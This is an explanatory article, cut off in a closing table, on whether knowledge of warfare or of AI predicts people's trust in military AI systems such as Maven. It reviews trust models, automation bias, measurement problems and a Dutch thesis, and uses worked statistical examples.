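# Does domain knowledge rather than AI knowledge predict trust in military AI systems?

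## What is meant by domain knowledge, AI knowledge and trust

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets and plan supplies, and a person usually decides what to do about each suggestion. Researchers who study trust in military AI examine how far these people believe the software will do its job, and why. One possible reason is domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the subject the decision concerns, such as warfare for a targeting officer, aviation for a pilot or radiology for a doctor reading scans. Another is AI knowledge, a factual understanding of how AI works. In a 2025 survey experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, young adults who knew more about the military trusted a military AI system more, while those who knew more about AI did not.

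The question matters because armed forces must decide who should use these tools and what to teach them. If understanding warfare makes someone a better user, an army should give the tools to experienced staff and can keep lessons on machine learning short. If understanding AI matters more, a junior officer who can program might do better than a veteran who cannot. The American Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Such rapid growth leaves little time to train users in either subject.

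### Software that advises and weapons that select targets

A decision-support system is software that makes recommendations that a human may accept or reject. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that such systems go back to the 1970s. Early ones used elaborate handwritten decision trees, whereas newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) in *Beyond Targeting*, a modern military system takes in many kinds of data, produces information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, gives all users a shared view of the situation and sends information directly to existing systems. An air defender might get a list of aircraft that could pose a threat, with the units able to intercept them. A supply planner might get a list of the units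 most likely to run short of ammunition.

Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best-known American example. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven's image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets in drone or satellite video, and a person checks the label. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons for the strike, and a person gives the order.

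US policy sorts weapons by the role of the human operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A human-supervised weapon does the same, but an operator watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

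A system's engineering alone does not determine which label fits. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which can fly an entire mission alone, though its operators reportedly still make the final decision on each attack. The way such systems are used may also change. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said in response that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

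This difference affects how surveys about trust should be interpreted. Trusting Maven's yellow box means accepting a label that one can still check, whereas trusting an autonomous weapon means accepting whatever it does after launch. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and they want the debate to avoid the unqualified term "AI" as far as possible. Similarly, a survey respondent who reports trusting "military AI" may be thinking of a system like Maven, an autonomous weapon, or a robot from a film.

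### What studies count as knowledge

The most direct way to measure domain knowledge is a test, which might ask people to define a battalion, identify an aircraft or say when a soldier may open fire. The result depends on the questions chosen, and a good test takes effort to write. Asking people to rate their own knowledge is quicker, but self-ratings also reflect confidence, and confident people may be readier to say that they trust a machine. Years of service are easy to record but hard to interpret, since a sergeant with fifteen years in logistics may know very little about targeting.

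Task skill, which is how well a person does a specific task without help, is narrower than domain knowledge. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured it in an experiment with US Army cadets at West Point and members of the public. In five practice rounds, participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Someone good at telling shapes apart could do this well without knowing anything about air warfare.

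Studies often measure domain knowledge only by membership of the profession. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose expertise we have to infer from their position. That inference is reasonable, but membership brings more than knowledge of war. West Point teaches all its cadets about warfighting and how to work with AI, and the cadets whom Kahn and colleagues surveyed scored higher than comparable civilians on every AI index in the study. If cadets and civilians treat a machine's advice differently, the comparison alone cannot show whether military knowledge, AI knowledge or something else about cadets explains the difference.

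Measures of AI knowledge are no tidier. Kahn and colleagues separate three things and then combine them:

- AI knowledge is the score on a quiz of two questions.
- AI familiarity is having heard about AI from friends or family, or having read about it in the news or elsewhere.
- AI experience covers programming, an advanced technical degree, and the use of certain applications that the respondent recognises as AI.
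- AI background is an index that combines the other three.

Even these boundaries blur a little, because recognising that an application contains AI is itself AI knowledge. The quiz has a different weakness. In the survey of 9,000 people from which the measure comes, only 25 answered the questions correctly, so full marks identified very few people and did not distinguish among the rest. Horowitz and Kahn, who ran that survey, gave the quiz a fifth of the weight in the background index and gave familiarity and experience two fifths each. Among the 236 West Point cadets, 33 got both questions right, and the 2026 paper raised the quiz's weight to a third. The same answers can therefore produce different index scores. A person with a perfect quiz score of 1 and a score of 0.3 on each of the other parts has an AI background of 0.44 under the old weights and 0.53 under the new ones.

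None of these measures cover knowledge of how often a particular tool makes mistakes, and on what. Someone who can explain how a neural network learns may not know that a particular target-recognition model mistakes farm trucks for missile launchers, while an artillery officer who has used it for a month might. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy on autonomy in weapons requires training so that operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The policy covers weapons, so it may not apply to software that only advises. A 2023 international declaration, which Kahn and colleagues say nearly 60 countries have endorsed, is broader and urges such training for people who use military AI or approve its use.

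### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform as it should when something is at stake, whereas reliance is the act of following the system's recommendation. An officer may trust a tool but have no time to use it, or doubt it but use it anyway because the commander expects it. Lushenko points out that leaders set norms that influence whether their subordinates adopt a new technology, and that some subordinates may therefore only appear to trust it.

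Lushenko combines attitude and act by defining trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. Some scholars, Lushenko adds, call this "calibrated trust". Kahn and colleagues use calibration more strictly, to mean a match between what people expect of a system and how accurate it really is. The stricter sense is more useful because, under Lushenko's definition, a person who confidently uses a bad system trusts it, and the definition gives no basis for calling that trust mistaken.

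An invented example shows why a trust score is not enough. Two analysts each give a recognition system 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire. Each then classifies 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from the system, which is right about 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer and rejecting correct advice gives the wrong one.

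| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 |
| Correct advice followed (out of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| Total advice followed (out of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Right final answers (out of 100) | 92 | 68 |

The analysts report the same trust and rely on the system equally often, but A gets 92 answers right and B gets 68. The system alone gets 80, so B would have done better by accepting every recommendation. B follows four in five recommendations whether they are right or wrong. Real groups can differ in a similar way. The West Point cadets and the public had nearly the same average trust score, but the cadets followed wrong advice less often.

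Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Much of the difficulty in calibrating trust is that reliability varies with the situation. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% of the time under cloud. If half the days are cloudy, it is right 80% of the time overall. A user who expects 80% every day is right about the average but trusts the system too little in clear weather and too much under cloud.

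### How researchers measure trust

Most of the evidence on attitudes comes from questionnaires. A standard one is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Some statements express trust, such as that the system is reliable, and others express suspicion, such as that it is deceptive. One statement is that the respondent is familiar with the system. This complicates research on whether familiarity raises trust, because people who are more familiar with the system score slightly higher on trust even if their other answers are the same.

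Other studies measure attitudes to AI in general. Kahn and colleagues used seven statements adapted from existing scales of attitudes to AI and new technology. Respondents said, among other things, whether AI is exciting, has many beneficial applications, is sinister, or is more accurate than people. Anyone can respond to such statements, including people who have never seen a military system. But finding AI exciting is very different from believing a particular label on a screen. A single total score can also hide opposing attitudes. The cadets, for example, were more likely than the public both to call AI exciting and to worry about its dangers.

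In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, US Army researchers Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to develop a measure of trust better suited to combat. They thought the published scales were too general to capture what trust in a weapon means in combat, and relied mainly on data from civilians or from young personnel with little military experience. Asking whether a system is "dependable" may not bring to mind the stress of battle or the possibility of killing the wrong person.

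In their own questionnaire, soldiers compare an AI system with a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier they would otherwise depend on. The items cover staying concealed, avoiding fire on one's own side, providing covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out an order to kill without constant instruction. The researchers gathered data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events that ranged from a table-top war game to live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots. At one live event, they assigned soldiers to groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. This design is well suited to studying calibration because it allows researchers to test whether trust follows performance. However, there was also some unplanned variation in how the equipment performed, and the exercise stopped when all three drones had broken.

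Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not clearly measure trust. They ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, on responses from three of the events. One group of questions concerned whether the device followed the mission plan and functioned properly, another its negligence or danger, and a third how it compared with a soldier. A fourth group made little sense, because questions that expressed trust counted against it. The team partly blamed confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once. The three events had only 67 participants between them, which is few for a factor analysis, so the odd result may be due as much to the sample as to the questions.

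Their criticism of the general scales still seems fair. It is also a reason not to use their questionnaire for a tool like Maven, whose users mostly read screens in headquarters and don't need it to guard their flank. Measuring a staff officer's trust in a ranked list of strike options would require different questions.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms, a distinction they take from an earlier medical review. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a radar operator overlooks an approaching aircraft. Experiments in which every participant gets a recommendation can detect only errors of commission.

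But following wrong advice is a sign of bias only if the user could have known better. If a system is right 80% of the time and the user cannot check it and has no better source of information, the best policy is to follow it every time and accept 20 mistakes in 100. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted errors only in rounds where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

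Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a system's advice when following it would have been better. It can persist even when people have evidence that the system is more reliable than the alternative. The same person can make both mistakes over many decisions. Analyst B followed 16 pieces of wrong advice and rejected 16 pieces of correct advice in one sitting. A real user might do this by following the system's advice on night-time images, where it is poor, and rejecting it on daytime images, where it is good. Kahn and colleagues write at one point that high automation bias requires low algorithm aversion. That would be true if each person had a fixed readiness to accept advice from machines, but it need not be true of errors over many decisions. Both errors occurred in each of the groups that Kahn and colleagues tested, although group totals cannot show how often the same person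 made both.

Researchers often measure reliance as a switching rate, the share of trials in which a person changes an initial answer after receiving advice. This rate is easy to misread. People who are good at the task will switch less when advised by an accurate system because its advice more often matches their first answer. A person who keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice may distrust the system, or may have no view of it and just feel sure of the answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of aversion cannot distinguish between these explanations. The ambiguity matters most for experts, who have more reason than novices to feel sure.

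## Why either kind of knowledge might raise or lower trust

Knowledge could affect trust in a machine by making people feel sure of their own answers, but it could also do so in other ways. Psychologists identified several of these well before the current generation of AI, by studying autopilots, factory controllers and warning systems. Two of their reviews are still the usual starting point.

### Two models of trust in automation

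In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) propose that people's beliefs about a system produce some degree of trust, which combines with other attitudes to form an intention to use the system. That intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. In their model, self-confidence affects the intention, as do workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the system. Self-confidence can therefore change what people do without changing how much they trust the system.

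The beliefs behind trust concern the system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). AI knowledge most obviously informs beliefs about process. Domain knowledge helps people judge performance, since they have to recognise a wrong answer before counting it against the system. Lee and See treat earlier experience with automation as part of the personal and cultural background that people bring to a new system. Their diagram has no separate place for domain knowledge, which would have to affect trust through beliefs about performance or through self-confidence.

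A recent US Army experiment supports treating trust and reliance as separate. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators four simulated flying tasks at once and let them switch on automation for each. The aviators rated their general trust in technology and, after each trial, their trust in this system on the scale by Jian and colleagues. Neither score predicted how much they used the automation. They were more willing to accept its prompts when their workload was high, and more willing to hand over some tasks than others. A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but the result is what one would expect if trust is only one of several influences on use.

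Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in automation*, sorted the findings of 127 studies into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances and the person's state at the time, and learned trust comes from experience. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that domain expertise belongs to the situational layer, along with self-confidence, mood and attention. Although expertise takes years to acquire, this placement makes more sense if expertise is relative to the task, since an artillery officer may be an expert at one task and a novice at another.

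Experience with technology belongs to learned trust. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to programming tools, divides learned trust into trust formed before first use and trust that develops during use. Experience with similar systems, the maker's reputation and insight into the technology all shape trust before first use, so AI knowledge belongs there. A survey about a system that respondents have never used can measure only this initial trust.

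Neither model establishes whether expertise raises or lowers trust. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) suggests that users may trust a system less if they are experts in the process it automates. McGrath and colleagues describe one meta-analysis in which users' characteristics had little influence on trust in robots, and another in which competence and expertise strongly predicted trust in AI. But "expertise" is too broad a category to show an army which kind to look for. In *Trust in Prediction Models* (2021), a small pilot study, all the participants had a background in agriculture and food and similar experience with predictive models, yet two trusted the model highly and two distrusted it.

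### A rule for when to rely

People seem to rely on a system roughly when they think it is more accurate than they are in a given case. This makes it easier to see whether each kind of knowledge should raise or lower trust. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, cite earlier work in which users often chose not to use automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeded their trust in the machine.

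Suppose a system classifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time, and five people apply the rule to 100 aircraft. Each person must either follow the system for all 100 or ignore it for all 100.

| | Own accuracy | Believed own accuracy | Believed system accuracy | Choice | Right answers | Right answers from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55% | 55% | 80% | Follow | 80 | 55 |
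| Expert | 90% | 90% | 80% | Ignore | 90 | 80 |
| Overconfident expert | 75% | 90% | 80% | Ignore | 75 | 80 |
| Novice who underrates the system | 55% | 55% | 50% | Ignore | 55 | 80 |
| Expert who overrates the system | 90% | 90% | 95% | Follow | 80 | 90 |

The novice, the expert and the overconfident expert all correctly believe that the system is right 80% of the time, so their trust is equally high and perfectly calibrated. Yet the novice relies on the system completely and the two experts don't rely on it at all. Ignoring it gets the expert 10 more right answers than relying on it would, but gets the overconfident expert 5 fewer. A researcher can't tell the two experts apart from their trust and reliance without also knowing how well each could do alone.

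AI knowledge changes a different column, the estimate of the system's accuracy, and a better estimate can raise or lower reliance. If both people learned the system's real accuracy, the novice who underrates it would rely on it more and get 25 more answers right, while the expert who overrates it would rely on it less and get 10 more right. A study that averaged the two would find that learning about the system had no effect on how often people relied on it, even though both became more accurate.

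The two kinds of knowledge can also be more useful together. In the earlier example, the system is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% under cloud, and half the days are cloudy. An expert who knows this, and who is right 90% of the time in any weather, should follow the system on clear days and ignore it on cloudy ones, for an average of 92.5%. Someone who is right 75% of the time, and knows it, would average 85% by doing the same. The novice gains nothing from knowing how cloud affects the system, because its 65% accuracy under cloud is still better than the novice's 55%. A user with general AI knowledge may still not know how weather affects the system, but might think to ask what weather the training images came from.

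The rule is a standard for judging decisions, but it poorly describes how people make them. Lee and See point out that experienced decision makers seldom calculate consciously. People also base their trust on a system's category, on rumour and on feeling. The rule treats every error as equally bad, even though firing on a friendly aircraft and letting a hostile one through have very different consequences. It also leaves out the option of checking each recommendation, which can produce better results than either the person or the system alone.

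### What domain knowledge might do

Domain knowledge has its clearest advantage in checking a system's answers. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods to people with at least a year of university coursework in entomology and to people who knew little or nothing about it. Each picture came with a label from a simulated classifier, which was wrong on 21 of them. The correct labels all came first in half the conditions and last in the other half. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures.

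The novices over-relied on the classifier because they could not spot its mistakes. Once the errors began, experienced participants who had started with correct labels adjusted their trust more than any other group. Experienced participants who started with the errors reported the lowest average trust, which Nourani and colleagues interpret as a lasting bad first impression. Their low trust was not unreasonable, though, because the classifier was wrong more often than right. Being able to check a system therefore makes experts' trust follow what it does, but it can also leave them stuck with a judgement they formed in the first few minutes.

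Most of the novices in this study were computing students, and whatever they knew about software evidently did not stop them from accepting wrong labels. This only hints that a general technical education is a poor substitute for knowledge of butterflies, because the study did not set out to compare the two kinds of knowledge and the groups differed in both.

Self-confidence is harder to assess because it may or may not reflect skill. In one study that Lee and See describe, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The drivers in the familiar city had better grounds for relying on their own judgment. In another study, people were more confident in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, so their greater confidence did not reflect greater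 skill.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that the more confident people are in their ability to do a task, the less a decision aid will influence them. They also cite research in which people with too little confidence blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes and so kept relying on a bad system.

Researchers disagree about whether self-confidence lowers trust itself or only reliance. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) cites studies in which more confident people trusted automation less and preferred to keep control. Lee and See report an analysis in which trust in a particular controller was independent of self-confidence. If they are right, an expert could report high trust in a system on a questionnaire and still not rely on it.

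Experts are not always more confident than novices. Lee and See describe a comparison in which students were more confident in themselves than pilots, distrusted automation more and handed fewer tasks to it. The researcher attributed this to the pilots' familiarity with automation. But pilots also know more about flying, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of familiarity with automation.

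Professional identity could lower trust for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An officer's standing depends partly on knowing things that outsiders don't. In *Trusting AI*, a US Army War College study that grew out of two years of observing targeting exercises, Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) note that most AI expertise lies in industry and universities. They warn that the military risks its status as a profession if its members fail to master what they need to know about these tools. It would be understandable if officers rejected AI to protect their status, though Pfaff and colleagues do not argue that they do. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its colour and sound, and who felt uncomfortable working at a distance from it after computers arrived. The operator had lost useful information as well as a craft, and it is hard to say which loss mattered more.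 If identity is the cause, resistance should ease once a profession treats the technology as part of its own expertise, for instance through the new skill categories and technology corps that Pfaff and colleagues recommend for the army.

Domain knowledge might also raise trust, because people who know a field know how often its practitioners get things wrong. For Pfaff and colleagues, trusting a military system includes expecting it to do at least as well as people would without it, so the human error rate is part of the judgement. If trained crews identify 75% of aircraft correctly under pressure, a veteran who knows this will be impressed by a system that gets 80% right. A civilian who has the same estimate of the system's accuracy but supposes that crews get 95% right will find it alarming. Lee and See also report that people who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it after seeing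 it fail, and someone used to human error might be less shocked. This explanation is plausible, but Pfaff and colleagues offer it as part of a definition and did not test whether knowledge of human error changes trust.

Knowledge and trust may also have a common cause. People who approve of the armed forces are probably more likely to read about them, to join them and to believe that they choose their equipment well. These people would score higher on both a test of military knowledge and a trust questionnaire, even if the knowledge itself had no effect on trust.

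Trust of this sort is often trust in the institution more than in the machine. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because the profession is trained and regulated, without knowing anything about the individual. Horowitz and Kahn similarly write that confidence in AI may come from faith in the programmers, the testers and the evaluation process.

Serving in the military might have such an effect too. Pak and colleagues expected military participants to trust automation more than civilians, and to lose less trust when it failed, because of their training, discipline and habit of following procedures. When they wrote, no study had shown that military culture affects trust in automation. Their own sample gives little support to the simplest version of the idea. The 53 West Point cadets averaged 51.6 on a scale of readiness to be complacent about everyday automation, and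 the 59 civilian students averaged 51.5, where possible scores run from 16 to 80. But the scale covers things like cash machines, and cadets may not think more highly of banks than civilians do, whereas approval of the army should matter more when the army owns the tool.

### What AI knowledge might do

People who understand AI should know where it tends to fail. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that has learned to recognise tanks from pictures taken in the desert and is then shown one partly covered in snow. It will probably make a mistake, and a user who knows how such models learn can predict this. That knowledge may lower some people's trust. But Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small unpredictable fault damages trust more than a large constant one. A user who knows that snow is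 the problem has less reason to distrust the classifier in the desert. Awareness of limits should therefore lower reliance in some situations and leave it unchanged or even raise it in others. A single question about trust in "the system" would miss these differences.

Using AI may make people comfortable with it. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, people who feel able to use automation well also trust it more and are more willing to use it. Lee and See explain how this could reinforce itself. People mostly learn how good automation is by relying on it, so someone who starts with slightly more trust uses it, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone who starts with slightly less stays with manual control and sees nothing that would change their mind. A small difference in early experience could become a large difference in trust between two people of equal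 knowledge. Enthusiasts also seek out new technology, so some of the association between use and trust must come from trust leading to use.

People who are comfortable with a system can still judge it badly. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who had several tasks to do failed to notice when highly reliable automation went wrong. Researchers got the same result with very experienced pilots. Experience teaches users about a system's errors only if they notice them, and people who trust a system highly tend to check it less often.

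Finally, Horowitz and Kahn predict that reliance on AI rises and then falls as AI background increases. They expect people with no background to be wary and reject good advice from AI. They expect those with a little to rely on AI too much, because they know enough to think they understand it but too little to recognise its limits. People with a substantial background are expected to fall in between and rely on it about as much as its accuracy warrants. Their experiment with 9,000 adults was designed to detect this pattern.

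The prediction draws on psychological research on the "beginners bubble", in which people with a superficial grasp of a subject become overconfident in what they know. That overconfidence does not necessarily extend to AI itself. A beginner who first learned that chatbots invent references could become just as overconfident in rejecting AI. The predicted hump in trust therefore depends on beginners first picking up a favourable picture of AI, which may be more likely in years of excitement about the technology than after a run of publicised failures.

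If trust peaks at a moderate level of AI knowledge, a straight line fitted to survey data can come out nearly flat and hide the relationship. The Twente result for AI knowledge could therefore mean that such knowledge doesn't matter, that awareness of AI's limits lowers trust about as much as comfort through use raises it, or that trust peaks at a moderate level of knowledge.

### Telling the explanations apart

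The Twente result for military knowledge also has more than one possible explanation. Self-confidence and professional identity cannot explain it, because they would lower trust or reliance. Awareness of human error and approval of the military would both raise trust, and they have very different implications for training. A course can teach people how often soldiers misidentify targets, whereas one that merely attracts admirers of the army will look effective without teaching anyone to judge a tool.

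A researcher could test whether approval of the armed forces or awareness of human error explains the result by measuring approval as well as knowledge. If approval explains it, the link between knowledge and trust should shrink among people with the same level of approval, and it should be weaker for a foreign army's system than for one's own. If awareness of human error explains it, critics of the military who know its accident record should trust the system more than critics who don't. To study reliance and calibration, the researcher would also have to let people use a system of known accuracy and record how well they do without it.

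| Mechanism | Stated trust | Reliance | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain knowledge** | | | |
| Ability to check the output | Rises or falls with the performance observed | Lower when advice is wrong | Better, unless early errors leave a lasting impression |
| Self-confidence | Unchanged or lower | Lower | Trust may stay accurate while reliance is right or wrong, depending on real skill |
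| Professional identity | Lower | Lower, even when the system is good | Worse for a good system |
| Awareness of human error | Higher | Higher if people do worse than the system | Less expectation of perfection, but no better estimate of the system's accuracy |
| Prior approval of the institution | Higher | Higher for the institution's own tools | No better, and worse if the tool is poor |
| **AI knowledge** | | | |
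| Awareness of limits | Lower overall, or only for known weak spots | Lower in weak spots, the same or higher elsewhere | Better |
| Comfort through use | Higher | Higher | Better if users notice errors, worse if they stop checking |
| Overconfidence after a little learning | Probably highest with a little background | Lowest with no background, highest with a little, in between with a lot | Best with a lot of background |

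## Surveys that measure knowledge and trust

The Twente result comes from Chiara Biester's bachelor's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2025). Biester randomly assigned young adults to read one of two descriptions of a military AI system. One described a decision-support system that made recommendations to a human commander, and the other described a system that engaged a target by itself. Both groups saw several scenarios of the system in action and rated their trust in it on the Trust in Automation Scale.

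Participants trusted the system significantly more when it only advised. The thesis's abstract reports that trust was positively correlated with military knowledge but not with AI knowledge. It doesn't give the number of participants, how knowledge was measured, or the size of either correlation. Its wording could mean that AI knowledge had a weak, nonsignificant positive correlation with trust, no correlation, or a negative one.

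The finding about advice and autonomy is more secure because the descriptions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. It also agrees with a far larger survey, though that survey asked whether uses of AI were appropriate, which isn't the same as asking whether people trust the systems. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. (Horowitz and Kahn's survey, also of 9,000 people, is a separate one.) The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country found that last use the least appropriate. Among the three lethal uses, approval fell as the human role shrank.

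Biester measured knowledge that participants already had, so the interests, schooling or politics that led them to acquire it could also explain their trust. The correlation therefore can't show that learning about the military would make anyone trust the system more. To show that, a researcher would have to teach a random half of the participants about warfare and compare them with the rest. A correlation calculated across both versions of the system could also hide a difference between them. Military knowledge might raise trust in a system that only advises a commander, who can check its suggestions, but not in one that fires by itself.

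### Comparing two correlations

In the thesis, trust had a statistically significant correlation with military knowledge but not with AI knowledge. That difference in significance doesn't show that military knowledge matters more.

Suppose that in a survey of 100 people, trust has a correlation of 0.25 with military knowledge and 0.10 with AI knowledge, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlation with military knowledge is significant, so the researcher could truthfully write that trust was correlated with military knowledge but not with AI knowledge.

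Both figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.06 to 0.43 for military knowledge and from −0.10 to 0.29 for AI knowledge. The true correlation could easily be 0.2 for both.

What the researcher needs to test is the difference of 0.15. The ordinary test for comparing two correlations assumes that they come from separate groups of people. Here they come from the same people and share the same trust scores, which makes them "dependent". A standard choice in this case is Williams's test:

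t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₃) ÷ ( 2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₃)³ ) ]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of trust with military knowledge and with AI knowledge, r₃ is the correlation between the two kinds of knowledge, n is the number of people, m is the average of r₁ and r₂, and D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₃² + 2r₁r₂r₃. With 100 people, t has to reach about 1.98 for the difference to be significant. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true correlations were equal. The result depends on r₃, so the table gives results for three values of it.

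| Correlation between military and AI knowledge | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 1.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

None of these differences is significant. If the two kinds of knowledge correlated at 0.3, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in five. The same correlations would differ significantly in a sample of about 230, but an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size would require about 460 people.

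Failing to find a difference wouldn't prove that both kinds of knowledge matter equally. The real Twente correlations might also be further apart than the invented ones, and the sample might be larger, so the difference could pass the test. But the comparison in the abstract does not establish that difference.

### Other explanations for the Twente result

Even a significant difference could come from who took part. If people in a sample barely differ in what they know, their knowledge can't explain much of the variation in their trust. Suppose that military knowledge and AI knowledge each correlate at 0.25 with trust in the whole adult population. Young adults have grown up with much the same technology, so they may know similar amounts about AI. If their AI knowledge varied only 40% as much as the population's, its correlation with trust would fall to about 0.10 in the sample. The sample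 would then show the same pair of correlations as the invented survey, even though both kinds of knowledge predict trust equally well in the whole population.

Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it may have affected the military knowledge scores as well. If few of Biester's participants had served or studied warfare, most would have scored low, and the correlation she found would be weaker than in a more varied group.

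A poor knowledge test also weakens the measured correlation with trust. If only 36% of the variation in quiz scores reflected real differences in knowledge, and the rest came from guessing and badly chosen questions, a true correlation of 0.25 would be measured as 0.15. Comparing a good military test with a poor AI test would therefore make military knowledge look like a stronger predictor, relative to AI knowledge, than it is.

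Self-ratings are also hard to compare because people judge themselves by different standards. The pilot study *Trust in Prediction Models* scored four people's expertise in prediction in three ways. An agricultural economist scored 2 out of 5 when rating their own familiarity with certain statistical terms, but the researchers gave them 4.5 for background and 4.5 for the technical language they used in the interview. An agricultural researcher scored 2.75 by self-rating and 5 on both other measures. If experts underrate themselves and beginners don't, self-rated knowledge could fail to correlate with trust even when actual knowledge does.

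Some people also choose high numbers whatever the question. In their survey, Jungherr and colleagues expected people worried about AI's risks to be less supportive of military AI, but found them slightly more supportive. They suggest that such people may see AI as powerful and fear falling behind other countries, or that a high risk rating may just mean that someone thinks AI is important. The habit of choosing high numbers may also help to explain the result. In a survey that relied on self-ratings, this habit would make trust correlate with both domain knowledge and AI knowledge, so it is a poor explanation for a correlation with only one of them.

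Approval of the military is a better candidate, because it would mainly affect military knowledge. Jungherr and colleagues measured hawkishness by asking people questions such as whether war is sometimes necessary and whether their country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics. Among people with similar views of AI and of world politics, each extra point of hawkishness on a seven-point scale went with 0.17 points more support for military AI. The survey did not measure knowledge, so it can't show whether hawkish people know more about the armed forces.

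If knowledge has no effect of its own on trust, the correlation that approval of the military creates between them is roughly the product of its correlations with each. If both of those were 0.3, the result would be only 0.09. In the invented survey, controlling for approval would then reduce the correlation between military knowledge and trust from 0.25 to 0.18, which would no longer be significant with 100 people. To account for the whole 0.25, approval would need correlations of about 0.5 with both knowledge and trust, which seems high. Approval may well explain part of the Twente result, but there is no strong reason to think it explains all of that result.

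In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society. Each one-point increase in that belief was associated with 0.45 points more support. They suspect that everyday experience of AI is behind this, but they measured opinions about AI's benefits, which people can form without using or understanding AI.

### Tested AI knowledge and AI experience

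A survey of the American public separates experience from knowledge more clearly. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) questioned representative samples of 1,000 adults in 2018 and 2020 about self-driving cars, surgery by machine, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence. In 2020 they also gave each person an AI background score from 0 to 5. People earned a point each for using AI at home, using it at work and letting it choose music or films, and up to two for a quiz.

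The table shows how much support for each technology, on a scale from 1 to 4, changed with each extra point on the full score or on one of its parts. The figures control for age, sex, race, education, political party and a few other differences. An asterisk marks associations significant at the 5% level.

| Technology | Full AI background score | AI at home or work | AI for music or films | Quiz |
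|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 0.093* | 0.158* | 0.196* | 0.019 |
| Autonomous surgery | 0.100* | 0.200* | 0.200* | −0.004 |
| Autonomous weapons | −0.012 | 0.088 | 0.024 | −0.143* |
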